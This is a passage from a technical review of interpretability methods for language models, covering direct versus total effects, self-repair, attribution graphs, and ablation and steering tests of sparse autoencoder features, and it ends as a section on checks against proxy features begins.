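Removing A while holding B at 1 lowers the output by 0.2, which is A's direct effect. If B can change, removing A also lowers B by 0.8, which lowers the output by another 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A's total effect is therefore 0.6. Nothing lies between B and the output, so B's direct and total effects are both 0.5.

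| Feature | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 |

B ranks first by direct effect, and A ranks first by total effect. Although both scores in the direct-effect column are direct effects, B's 0.5 is its total effect, while A's 0.2 is only a third of its total effect. The stroke regression compared HIV with age in the same way.

The direct effects add up to the output of 0.7. The total effects add up to 1.1, because the 0.4 that passes from A through B counts towards both features. A feature's share of the output therefore makes sense as a percentage only for direct effects. Total effects are more useful for predicting the effect of removing a feature.

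### What the common methods estimate

Current language models are transformers, which keep a running total of activations, called the residual stream, for each token. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to the running total. After the last layer, the model rescales (normalizes) the total and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get the logits.

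Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can put one component's output through this last step alone to get its direct contribution to the logits. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) shows that this contribution is a direct effect in the causal sense if the normalization scale is held fixed, whereas ablating the component measures its total effect. A component at an earlier token can affect the next word only through later attention heads, so its direct score is zero however much the answer depends on it.

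| Method | Effect it estimates | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution to the logits | Direct effect on the output | All other components and the normalization scale |
| Gradient times activation | Total effect of removal, by a straight-line estimate | Nothing after the component |
| Attribution patching (gradient times the difference in activation between two inputs) | Total effect of replacement, by a straight-line estimate | Nothing after the component |
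| Ablation or patching, rerunning all later layers | Total effect | Nothing after the component |
| Path patching | Effect along one chosen route | Everything off the route |
| Edge in an attribution graph | Direct effect of one feature on another | Other features, attention patterns and the normalization scale |

The entries for gradients assume that the calculation follows the gradient through all the later layers. Researchers often block the gradient at some of those layers, which turns the score into a direct effect or something between a direct and a total effect. In the example, path patching along the route from A through B gives 0.4. *IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) uses isolated path effects of this kind to find the parts of a model responsible for a task.

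Papers also use the same name for different effects. To measure a head's indirect effect, *Successor Heads* (2023) ablates the head and then restores its original output at the end of the model, so only the effect through later components remains. For A, that would be 0.4. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses "indirect effect" for the change in output when a component takes its value from another input and all later components respond. If A is zero on the other input, that gives 0.6. Both uses are legitimate, because Marks and colleagues treat the change of input as the cause and the component as the mediator. But a table that combined "indirect effects" from the two papers would mix different quantities.

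### Compensation by later components

Suppose a component contributes 1.0 to a logit directly, and later components restore 0.7 when a researcher removes it. Ablation then shows an effect of only 0.3. Researchers call this self-repair, and it can come about in two ways:

- A later component subtracts 0.7 whenever the first is active, and stops when the first is gone. The logit falls from 0.3 to 0.
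- A backup contributes nothing while the first component is active, and 0.7 when it is gone. The logit falls from 1.0 to 0.7.

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues found backup attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model. They studied sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Three attention heads contribute heavily to this prediction. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the margin between the right and wrong names by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate.

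McGrath and colleagues looked for the same effect in a 7-billion-parameter model, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They expected ablating a layer to change the output by at least as much as the layer's direct contribution, since removing it could also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the change was smaller. When a middle layer was ablated, later components made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. Wang and colleagues had suspected that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units, but this model was trained without it.

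Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads on ordinary text and found that the amount of repair varied greatly from one token to the next, so multiplying ablation scores by a constant would not correct for it. The repair sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. They attributed possibly 30% of it to normalization. Removing a head tends to shrink the residual stream, so the model divides everything that remains by a smaller number, which makes the other components' contributions larger even if their outputs haven't changed.

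Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose one. They took four models that were judging whether statements were true, and varied the strength λ of the neurons that carried most of the verdict. At λ = 1 these neurons had their normal values, at 0 they no longer distinguished true from false, and at −1 they had the values for the opposite verdict. Within this range, a later component's contribution to the verdict roughly followed a straight line,

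contribution = own + γλ,

where "own" and γ are constants for that component. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at two others fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that later components do not switch on in response to damage. They oppose the signal all the time, and ablation releases that opposition.

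This account may also cover backups. In the example, the component that subtracts contributes −0.7λ, and the backup contributes 0.7 − 0.7λ. Both contributions change with λ at the same rate, but the backup looks dormant until the ablation because its contribution is 0 at λ = 1 and 0.7 at λ = 0. However, the evidence comes mostly from one task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions because their weights promoted or suppressed words for truth and falsity. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), less opposition did not account for most of the repair. Removing ten heads from GPT-2 XL led to 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.51 came from components outside the group of known suppressors.

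Self-repair also means that a component's score depends on which other components are present. Gong and colleagues tested whether scores could pick out the eight backup heads in GPT-2 small. Ablating one head at a time in the intact model gave an AUC of 0.60, and attribution patching gave 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Scoring each head by how much its ablation effect grew once the three main heads were removed gave 0.94. They also proved that scores of individual components in the intact model cannot always distinguish a fully dormant backup from a component that does nothing.

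### Errors in straight-line estimates

Ablating every feature separately would mean rerunning the model thousands of times. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one calculation of gradients:

estimated effect = gradient × (new activation − original activation)

This is exact only if the output changes at a constant rate between the two values. In the earlier example, the output rises with its input up to 1 and then stays at 1. Here the input is a feature's activation.

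| Change in activation | Gradient at the start | Estimated effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| From 0.5 to 2.5 | 1 | +2 | +0.5 |

Attribution patching can underestimate or overestimate a feature's effect. Marks and colleagues found that it was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the first layer's MLP and in the residual stream of early layers. A ranking based on these scores can therefore place early features too low, even though the method is meant to estimate total effects. Averaging the gradient at ten points between the original and patched activations, as integrated gradients does for inputs, made the early estimates much more accurate but took more computation.

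### What attribution graphs hold fixed

An attribution graph shows how features affect one another and the output on one prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built such graphs for two Anthropic models, an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, using cross-layer transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it uses sparse features to predict an MLP's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLPs with these predictions gives a "replacement model".

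One way to build an attribution graph for a prompt is to fix the normalization scales and the attention patterns, which determine how much each head draws from each token, at their values in the original model. This method also adds back whatever the transcoder failed to predict, as constant error terms. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the graph, and each contribution is an edge.

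*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that these direct effects are exact but leave out any influence a feature has on attention patterns. This can leave out the most important step. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the token "B" in the prompt. It did not show how the model identified B as the correct option, because that information affected the answer through attention. Ameisen and colleagues write that they found many cases where this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless".

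A single edge is a direct effect, so the graph also needs a measure that includes longer routes. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge, rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, and call the resulting matrix M. The influence of one node on another is then the corresponding entry of

M + M² + M³ + …,

where M² covers routes of two steps, M³ covers routes of three, and so on. In the example with A and B, the influences on the output are 6/7 and 5/7, which match the total effects of 0.6 and 0.5 when multiplied by the output of 0.7. On 20 prompts, influence predicted the effects of ablation better than direct edges did.

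Using absolute values can misrank components when routes cancel. The component that contributes 1.0 has an influence of 1.0, and the later one that subtracts 0.7 has an influence of 0.41, so the first ranks higher. But removing the first changes the output by only 0.3, while removing the second changes it by 0.7.

Cross-layer transcoders can also make a mediated effect look direct. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small logical network with a known mechanism, where the transcoder turned a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps. Such a transcoder could give A a direct edge of 0.6 to the output and leave out the route through B. The sparsity penalty can encourage this, since a shortcut may need fewer active features. Ameisen and colleagues saw something similar on a prompt about Copenhagen, where separate transcoders for each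 layer showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features that the cross-layer version collapsed into features in the first layer.

### How much of the computation the graphs capture

Features never reconstruct a model's activations perfectly, and what they miss can also affect the output. Marks and colleagues therefore include the reconstruction errors as nodes in their graphs. In the 2024 version of their paper, these errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in Pythia-70M's activations. Even so, removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model. An error node combines everything the dictionary missed, so ranking it against single features compares what may be many features with one.

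To measure how much of a behaviour a graph explains, Marks and colleagues set every node outside it to its average value and calculate

faithfulness = (score with the graph − score with nothing) / (score of the full model − score with nothing).

About 100 nodes explained most of Pythia-70M's performance at matching verbs to singular or plural subjects, and about 500 explained most of Gemma 2 2B's. These figures leave out the first third of each graph, because early features respond to specific words, which differed between the test sentences and those used to build the graph. The graphs that Marks and colleagues interpreted in detail were smaller, with 86 and 223 nodes, and both had a faithfulness of 0.21, so their account of the mechanism covers about a fifth of the performance.

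Ameisen and colleagues give several figures for their own method:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Prompts on which the replacement model predicts the same next token | About 50% (18-layer model) |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% (18-layer model), 21.7% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |
| Share of the inputs to important nodes that does not come from error terms | 0.80 in one example graph |
| Share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt, not to error terms | 0.61 in the same graph |
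| Rank correlation between influence and ablation effect, for pairs of features | 0.72 |
| Cosine between a change's effects in the graph's model and in the original, one layer later | About 0.8 |

The 50% comes from a fairly hard test, which used only prompts that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence. The last two figures come from easier tests, which kept attention patterns fixed in the original model and so could not detect the effects that the graphs leave out. The mismatch between the two models also grew considerably over later layers.

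Readers usually see only part of the graph, because Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential nodes. In another example, this left 55 nodes and reduced the share of inputs not due to error to 0.70. They call their circuits a partial account. When the model refused a disguised request for malware, they could not trace why, because nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms. The graphs also omit inactive features, even though a model may answer because something has suppressed its "can't answer" features.

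Some researchers treat an attribution graph as a source of hypotheses to test in the original model. *DifFRACT* (2026) did this for image generators. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, editing features chosen from a graph corrected a colour bias more often than editing features that were merely active together. It also destroyed the object less often, though still in a third of cases.

### What to report with each score

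A table of internal scores should state the type of effect each number measures, what the calculation held fixed, and the baseline. The description of what was held fixed should include any components the researcher had already removed, since a backup component's score can depend on whether they were removed.

The baseline is the value that replaces the original activation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on true statements and 1 on false ones. Setting it to the average, 3, removes the difference between them. Setting it to 0 on a false statement moves it further from 5, which strengthens the signal that the ablation was supposed to remove. On the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use, the average corresponds to λ = 0 and an activation of 0 corresponds to λ = 1.5.

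For the two features at the start, a complete table would look like this:

| Feature | Score | Type of effect | Held fixed | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | Direct | B, at its value on this input | A set to 0 |
| A | 0.6 | Total | Nothing after A | A set to 0 |
| B | 0.5 | Direct and total | A, which B does not affect | B set to 0 |

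## What happens when suspected features are intervened on?

Researchers have tested how often features that look important really affect a model's output by removing or amplifying them and measuring the change.

### The "keys" feature

GPT-2 small sometimes gives the wrong name in sentences like the earlier one about Mary, John and the drink. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) looked for dictionary features that could explain these failures. They generated 300 such prompts with random names, places and objects, and GPT-2 got 239 right (79.7%) and 61 wrong. They then compared the average activation of each of 24,576 features from layer 8 between the failures and the successes.

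The feature that differed most had an average activation of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes (Cohen's d = 2.93). Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, labels it as related to cryptographic keys. GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 prompts (93.3%) whose object was "the keys", compared with 19 of the 255 prompts (7.5%) that used one of the other seven objects. One possible explanation, which these correlations don't establish, is that the word "keys" activated a concept from cryptography, which then interfered with finding the name.

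Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran three checks on this explanation:

- They removed the feature's contribution at every token of the 45 prompts. Accuracy should have risen if the feature was causing the failures, but it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two.
- They predicted failure from the raw activations, which worked as well as using the top 100 features (AUC 0.929 and 0.927).
- They repeated the analysis with five random seeds, each giving a different set of prompts. Between 75.0% and 93.3% of the prompts about keys failed in every set, but the "cryptographic keys" feature ranked first only in the original one.

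The changes in ranking are less surprising given that the top ten features in the original set all had a d between 2.66 and 2.93 and included the features that ranked first in the other sets. All ten probably respond to the word "keys". This makes the ablation harder to interpret, because removing one of ten features with much the same information may change very little. The ablation also tests only whether the failures depend on the feature. Testing whether the feature is enough to cause a failure would require adding it to prompts about other objects.

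The word "keys" itself does cause failures. The object in the prompt was chosen at random, so the difference of more than 80 percentage points is an effect of the wording. The feature was active on 42 failures and three successes, the same split as among the prompts about keys, so it seems to have detected the word and nothing else about why GPT-2 fails.

### Features that match a concept but never activate

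Bal made a similar comparison in the small synthetic network that stored 22 known features, called concepts here to distinguish them from the dictionary's features. For each concept, Bal found the dictionary feature with the closest direction, ignoring its sign. Bal then gave the network inputs containing only that concept and measured the effect of removing the matched feature. If the feature was inactive on these inputs, removing it could not change anything.

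| Dictionary | Inactive, first run | Cosine of at least 0.90, re-run | Inactive among those, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded (13 active entries) | 17 of 22 | 18 of 22 | 3 of 18 |
| Well trained (4 active entries) | 2 of 22 | 22 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

The figure of 17 of 22 in Bal's abstract covers every matched pair, including the poor matches, although the abstract describes it as a share of the features that matched a concept with a cosine of at least 0.90. The re-run, which used the same settings but produced different weights, gives a fairer figure of 3 in 18.

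The inactive features in the well-trained dictionary had nearly perfect directions, with cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998. They were inactive because the network had stored some concepts in opposite directions along one axis. Suppose one concept adds 1 along the axis and another adds −1. A dictionary feature for the axis activates at ReLU(1) = 1 when the first concept is present and ReLU(−1) = 0 when the second is. The feature's direction matches both concepts equally well if sign is ignored, but someone monitoring its activation would never detect the second concept.

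The same feature can still steer the second concept, because setting it to −1 adds exactly what that concept would add. For the two inactive features in the well-trained dictionary, pushing in the negative direction changed the intended output 310 and 203 times as much as the other outputs on average. Removing either feature had no effect.

Bal also tried the method on GPT-2 small, using the same layer-8 dictionary as the "keys" study. Bal wrote prompts with and without each of 83 concepts and used the difference of means as the concept's direction. Only seven concepts had a matching feature, even with the required cosine lowered to 0.5, and one of the seven never activated on its concept. With so few cases, the true rate of such failures could be anywhere from below 1% to more than half. Removing a matched feature changed the logits of its own concept's words by a median of 1.63 times as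 much as those of other concepts, but the confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 5.34, so this is little evidence that the features have specific effects.

### Features for single words

A feature's expected effect is easier to specify if the feature responds to only one word. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed such features throughout five language models. They measured how much the word's logit changed wherever the feature was active, and compared this with the change from removing other features of similar strength. Removing the single-word features lowered the logit significantly more in 178 of 208 layer tests.

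| Model | Dictionary family | Layers with a significant effect | Features whose word kept roughly its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 96% |

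For the last column, Cho and colleagues used the activations at the same layer to rank possible words, then counted the features whose word stayed within about twice its previous rank.

They had chosen features whose directions were close to the vector that represents the word at the model's input, and this closeness alone might make a drop in the logit likely. When they compared the features with others whose directions were equally close to a word's vector, the effect was still significant in eight of nine conditions. This is good evidence that single-word features affect the output.

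But most of the effects were small. Features for ordinary nouns made up about half the total, and removing one lowered its word's logit by an average of 0.063, which reduces the odds of the word by about 6%. The average effect was much larger for digit features, at 0.522.

The effect on the output also depended on depth. With GemmaScope features in Gemma 2 2B, the average drop was 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter. Removing early features disrupted later layers about seven times as much in total as removing late features did, partly because more layers came after them.

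Cho and colleagues conclude that a feature's causal role depends on the dictionary family. They describe LlamaScope features as redundant because intervening on them so often left their words' rank unchanged. But the LlamaScope features came from Llama and DeepSeek models and the others from Gemma models, so the difference could come from the language model. A fairer comparison used 627 words that had a feature in both GemmaScope and BatchTopK dictionaries for the same Gemma model. The BatchTopK features had moderately larger effects on later layers, but only slightly larger effects on the word's own rank. The choice of dictionary seems to matter, but less than it appears to in the table.

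### Effects that change with the context

A feature can have a large effect on every prompt but affect different logits each time. Suppose a feature helps a model copy a word from earlier in the prompt. If the word is "apple", removing the feature lowers the logit for "apple" by 1, and if the word is "car", removing it lowers the logit for "car" by 1. As vectors over the two logits, these effects are (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which are perpendicular. Averaged over prompts with 50 different words, the effect on "apple" would be only −0.02.

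Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, developed Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis to study such cases. They remove one feature in up to 64 contexts where it is active and record the change in every logit as a vector. The average cosine between pairs of these vectors measures how consistent the effect is. They also test for two opposite directions, several clusters, or a small number of shared dimensions.

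They applied this to three kinds of dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. One group contained 239 features that were active on at least 90% of the prompts in a task such as copying, following a rule or translating. Only 3 of them had an effect in one consistent direction. A second group contained features that helped to change the country the model assigns to a city. Of the 10,632 with enough data, 25 had an effect in one consistent direction, and about 19% had effects that mostly stayed within a few dimensions. Many features in both groups fitted none of the categories, and the thresholds are a matter of judgement, so the exact shares are uncertain.

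Hoang and colleagues also removed all the features selected for a task at once. They used only prompts that the model normally answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. As a control, they removed random sets of the same size with similar activation frequency and strength. The results for the TopK dictionary were:

| Task | Features removed | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy after removing controls |
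|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a word | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Labelling groups of words | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Completing a rule | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translating a word | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

The selected features mattered more than the controls in all 12 combinations of task and dictionary, though in one case the results were close, at 95.7% and 98.3%. This is a strong result for features chosen by activation alone. But some of the features were selected for several tasks, so removing them may have damaged a general ability of the model, such as using examples in a prompt.

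### Choosing features by their effect on the output

A more direct way to choose features for steering is by their effect on the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) find the 20 words that a feature's direction most favours when multiplied by the model's output matrix. To get the feature's output score, they amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how probable the highest-ranked of those words becomes. An input score measures how often the words that activate the feature are on the same list.

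Few features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B had both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores were common in early layers and high output scores in late ones. One early feature responded strongly to "primary", but amplifying it had no useful effect, and amplifying it very strongly made the model repeat "school" over and over. A later feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced fluent sentences about hair.

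Arad and colleagues tested the output score on AxBench, the steering benchmark discussed earlier, with Gemma 2 9B.

| Steering method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary features as AxBench reported them | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues' features, unfiltered | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Features with an output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
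| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The two- to threefold improvement they report is relative to AxBench's published scores. Filtering raised the score of their own features by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The filter also discards concepts that have no effective feature, so the filtered average probably covers easier concepts than the averages for other methods. Even so, one short test per feature improved the score, and activations alone would not have shown which features to keep.

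A concept may also be split among several features with similar directions, only some of which rank highly. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, started with the top 100 features by activation statistics and replaced the lower half with random picks from ranks 50 to 150. Some of the 32 resulting sets steered Gemma 2 2B better than the original, though a few would be expected to by chance. More convincingly, choosing features close to the top-ranked ones improved steering success in all 24 combinations of model, task and ranking method, usually by less than two percentage points.

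Probe weights can help with selection if they are combined with activations. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements with instructions to judge them incorrectly, and used a linear probe that detects whether a statement is true. If w is the vector of probe weights, the probe's output is approximately

f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + …

Ranking features by the size of w·d leaves out f, so a feature can rank highly even if it is almost never active. Tiwari and colleagues removed sets of 16 features chosen in different ways and counted how often the model's answer switched between "True" and "False".

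| What they removed | Answers that switched |
|---|---|
| Features that contributed most to the probe's output, including activation | 17.6% |
| Features high in both the w·d ranking and a gradient ranking | 12.1% |
| Features with the largest w·d | 6.1% |
| Features with the largest gradients | 5.4% |
| Random features | 0.8% |
| The whole probe direction | about 18.1% |

Despite the paper's title, the probe direction did affect the answers here, and 16 features accounted for nearly all of its effect. The ranking by w·d missed most of those features. But removing features did not make the model more truthful. In a separate count for the features high in both rankings, 86 of 90 answer changes were from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The experiment covered one model and one layer.

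### A test of published steering claims

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported finding interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet and using them to steer it. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce the main results with Llama 3.1 8B and the LlamaScope dictionaries.

The basic results held up. One feature in layer 18 responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. Amplifying it changed the continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee, and suppressing it removed coffee from a sentence about Swedish breakfasts. Features for sadness, hypothetical statements and lists also had the expected effects.

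Other features were less predictable. Amplifying a tennis feature at strength 1 changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and only strength 2 produced tennis. A feature about coffee and health produced coffee at strength 5 but tea at strengths 6 and 8, where the output also became less grammatical. A feature labelled as being about pigeons changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin.

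Some features had a consistent effect but the wrong label. One labeled "references to coffee" also activated on "coffin", and suppressing it led the model to write "casket" instead. Its activations and its effect both fit a feature for the letters "coff". Steering revealed the mistake, which someone reading only the coffee examples would have missed.

Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so the failures don't show how common such features are. They argue that a few easily found failures are already a concern for anyone who wants to rely on steering for safety. That seems right, but some of the failures are weak evidence. They generated text with some randomness and one fixed seed, so almost any small change to the activations might have turned baseball into soccer. Repeated samples and steering in random directions would have shown whether the tennis feature caused the change.

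### Why a null result can mislead

Removing a feature may have no visible effect because something else has the same effect on the output. Suppose an output is 1 whenever feature A or feature B is active, and both respond to the word "keys". Removing either one leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. This can also happen when a dictionary splits a concept into several features. Ronge and colleagues found five coffee features in just layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, and removing one would leave the other four. Later components can also compensate, as backup attention heads do.

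Removing many features at once does not always solve this, because their effects can cancel. Tiwari and colleagues switched 31% of answers by removing the top 96 features that their two rankings shared, but only 10% by removing all 126, because the last 30 pushed the answer the other way.

The intervention may also come too late. If the word "keys" disrupts GPT-2's processing before layer 8, removing a layer-8 feature would not undo the disruption. The intervention may also be in the wrong place, since removing a feature only at the original token may leave copies that attention has carried to other tokens.

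Reconstruction error can hide an effect too. Subtracting a feature's contribution from the activations leaves whatever the dictionary failed to capture, which may include part of the same concept. Replacing the activations with the dictionary's reconstruction avoids this but can exaggerate the effect. Suppose a logit is 10 with the original activations, 8 with the reconstruction, and 7.5 with the reconstruction minus one feature. Removing the feature lowers the logit by 0.5, but comparing 7.5 with 10 would attribute a drop of 2.5 to it. Hoang and colleagues' geometry analysis therefore compares reconstructions with and without the feature.

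Sometimes an intervention shows no effect because of how it was measured or carried out. Counting switched answers misses changes too small to reverse a confident answer, which may be why Tiwari and colleagues found no switches in two of their 12 categories of statement. Bal's first steering code always pushed in the positive direction, and on a feature that needed a negative push, the network's ReLU made the effect exactly zero.

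### Why a positive result can mislead

A strong push can produce effects that a feature never has in normal use. Suppose a later layer responds to a feature only when its activation exceeds 5, and ordinary text never raises it above 3. Setting it to 10 changes the output, but the feature plays no part in the model's usual behaviour. Arad and colleagues' output score has this limitation because they compute it with a push of ten times the largest feature activation on the prompt. The score is suitable for finding features to steer with, but it doesn't show that the model uses them.

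Removing a feature can also take the activations outside their normal range. Ronge and colleagues found a feature with a label about climate change that was active on 96.67% of tokens. Setting it to zero would give the later layers inputs that rarely occur, so a drop in performance would not show that the model's performance depended on climate information.

Random features are a poor control for this kind of damage, because most dictionary features are inactive on any given input, so removing them does nothing. The 0.8% in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment is therefore easy to exceed. Their comparison with the features with the largest w·d is more informative. Removing those features took away more than twice as much of the activation vector as removing the features high in both rankings, but switched half as many answers. Hoang and colleagues' controls are better still, because their activation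 frequency and strength are similar to those of the features being tested.

Patching a direction can also change the output through a path that the model doesn't normally use, as Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described in 2023. Suppose unit u is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later layer uses u. Another unit, v, determines the output but is 0 on all normal inputs. A researcher takes an input without the concept, where (u, v) = (−1, 0), and one with it, where (u, v) = (1, 0), then replaces only the first input's component along the direction (1, 1) with the second's.

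The two inputs differ by (1, 1) along the direction (1, 1), so the patch changes (−1, 0) to (0, 1). This sets v to 1, which changes the output. The direction predicts the concept because it includes u, and it changes the output because it includes v, but without patching, the concept does not affect the output through this direction. Patching both units completely gives (1, 0), which leaves v at 0 and the output unchanged. If patching one direction has a larger effect than patching the whole activation vector, a hidden path of this kind is one possible explanation.

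## Which checks would catch a proxy?

Suppose a company uses a language model to draft replies to customers, and a researcher finds a dictionary feature that is active mostly on angry messages. When the feature is active, the reply usually opens with an apology. The researcher wants to claim that the feature represents anger and causes the model to apologise. Six steps can test this claim, and each misses some errors that the others can catch.

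### Step 1: Write down the claim and its rivals

"Causes the model to apologise" could mean several things, so the researcher first needs an estimand, a precise definition of the effect to measure. The estimand could be the average drop in the log probability that the reply starts with "Sorry" when the researcher sets the feature to zero at every token of an angry message. Doubling the feature, or setting it to zero only at the last token, would measure a different effect.

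The causal diagram for the claim is anger → feature → apology. But angry customers also use exclamation marks, which gives the claim three rivals:

| Explanation | What activates the feature | What produces the apology |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | Anger | The feature |
| Rival 1 | Exclamation marks | The feature |
| Rival 2 | Anger | Other parts of the model |
| Rival 3 | Exclamation marks | Other parts of the model |

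All four explanations predict that the feature will be active on most angry messages and that apologies will follow, so finding more such messages doesn't favor any of them. The researcher needs one kind of test to tell whether the feature responds to anger or to exclamation marks, and another to tell whether the apologies are caused by the feature or by something else in the model.

Writing down the estimand shows when evidence comes from the wrong level of Pearl's causal hierarchy, such as when a feature's activations are offered as proof of its effect. It can't rule out a rival explanation that nobody has thought of.

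### Step 2: Break the correlation in the data

Suppose a researcher thinks a feature detects anger, but it is active exactly when a message contains an exclamation mark. In natural messages, it correctly indicates whether the message is angry 90% of the time. The researcher can expose the proxy by testing it on 200 messages, with 50 for each combination of angry or not angry and with or without an exclamation mark. Its accuracy would fall to 50%.

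| Message | Number in 1,000 natural messages | Number in the balanced set | Is the feature right about anger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry, with "!" | 450 | 50 | Yes |
| Angry, without "!" | 50 | 50 | No |
| Calm, with "!" | 50 | 50 | No |
| Calm, without "!" | 450 | 50 | Yes |
| **Feature's accuracy** | **90%** | **50%** | |

On the balanced messages, the feature does no better than chance. A feature that tracked anger itself would score the same on both sets.

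The researcher should report all four rows as well as the overall accuracy, because features that make different errors can have the same overall accuracy. A feature that is active only when a message has both anger and an exclamation mark would score 95% on the natural messages and 75% on the balanced ones, and its errors would be angry messages without exclamation marks. A feature that is active when either is present would get the same scores, but its errors would be calm messages with exclamation marks.

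The 1,000 natural messages happen to contain just enough of the two rare combinations. With a stronger correlation, the researcher may have to write or edit messages instead. Even a very large dataset can't separate two things that always occur together, as with the letterhead and the signs of old age. Editing leaves the rest of the message unchanged, but adding an exclamation mark to "You're late" may make it angrier, so people should label the edited messages again.

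Balancing removes only the cues that the researcher balances, and angry messages may also contain more capital letters or swearing. Paraphrasing can help with cues that nobody has listed, because it changes much of the wording while keeping the meaning. If a feature stops activating on a paraphrase, it depended on something in the original wording. Token injection, which Ma and colleagues used on reasoning features, adds a cue without the concept to test whether the cue alone activates the feature.

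A related test measures how reliably a feature responds to texts like the ones that already activate it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 short texts that activated a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of the new texts that activated it. They didn't use a written label for the feature, so an inaccurate label could not lower the score.

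The features tested came from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 that other tests had rated highly interpretable, 82 had a sensitivity of at most 0.5, meaning that they activated on at most half of the new texts written to resemble their real examples. For 23 of these, sensitivity was at most 0.2. People also judged 62 of the texts that had failed to activate their feature, to check whether the texts themselves were at fault. Without knowing which texts had failed, the judges rated 79% of them indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, close to the 83% for other real examples.

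Tian and colleagues say that "many" interpretable features have poor sensitivity, but their count is 82 of 1,347, or 6%. The true share may be higher because they excluded rare features and those that needed more context than a short snippet. These exclusions removed 79% of the features in dictionaries of this size. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million.

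Low sensitivity shows that a feature covers less than its examples suggest. A proxy can still have high sensitivity, because a language model that imitates angry messages will probably copy their exclamation marks too. The feature in the example could therefore score close to 1.

### Step 3: Compare with baselines

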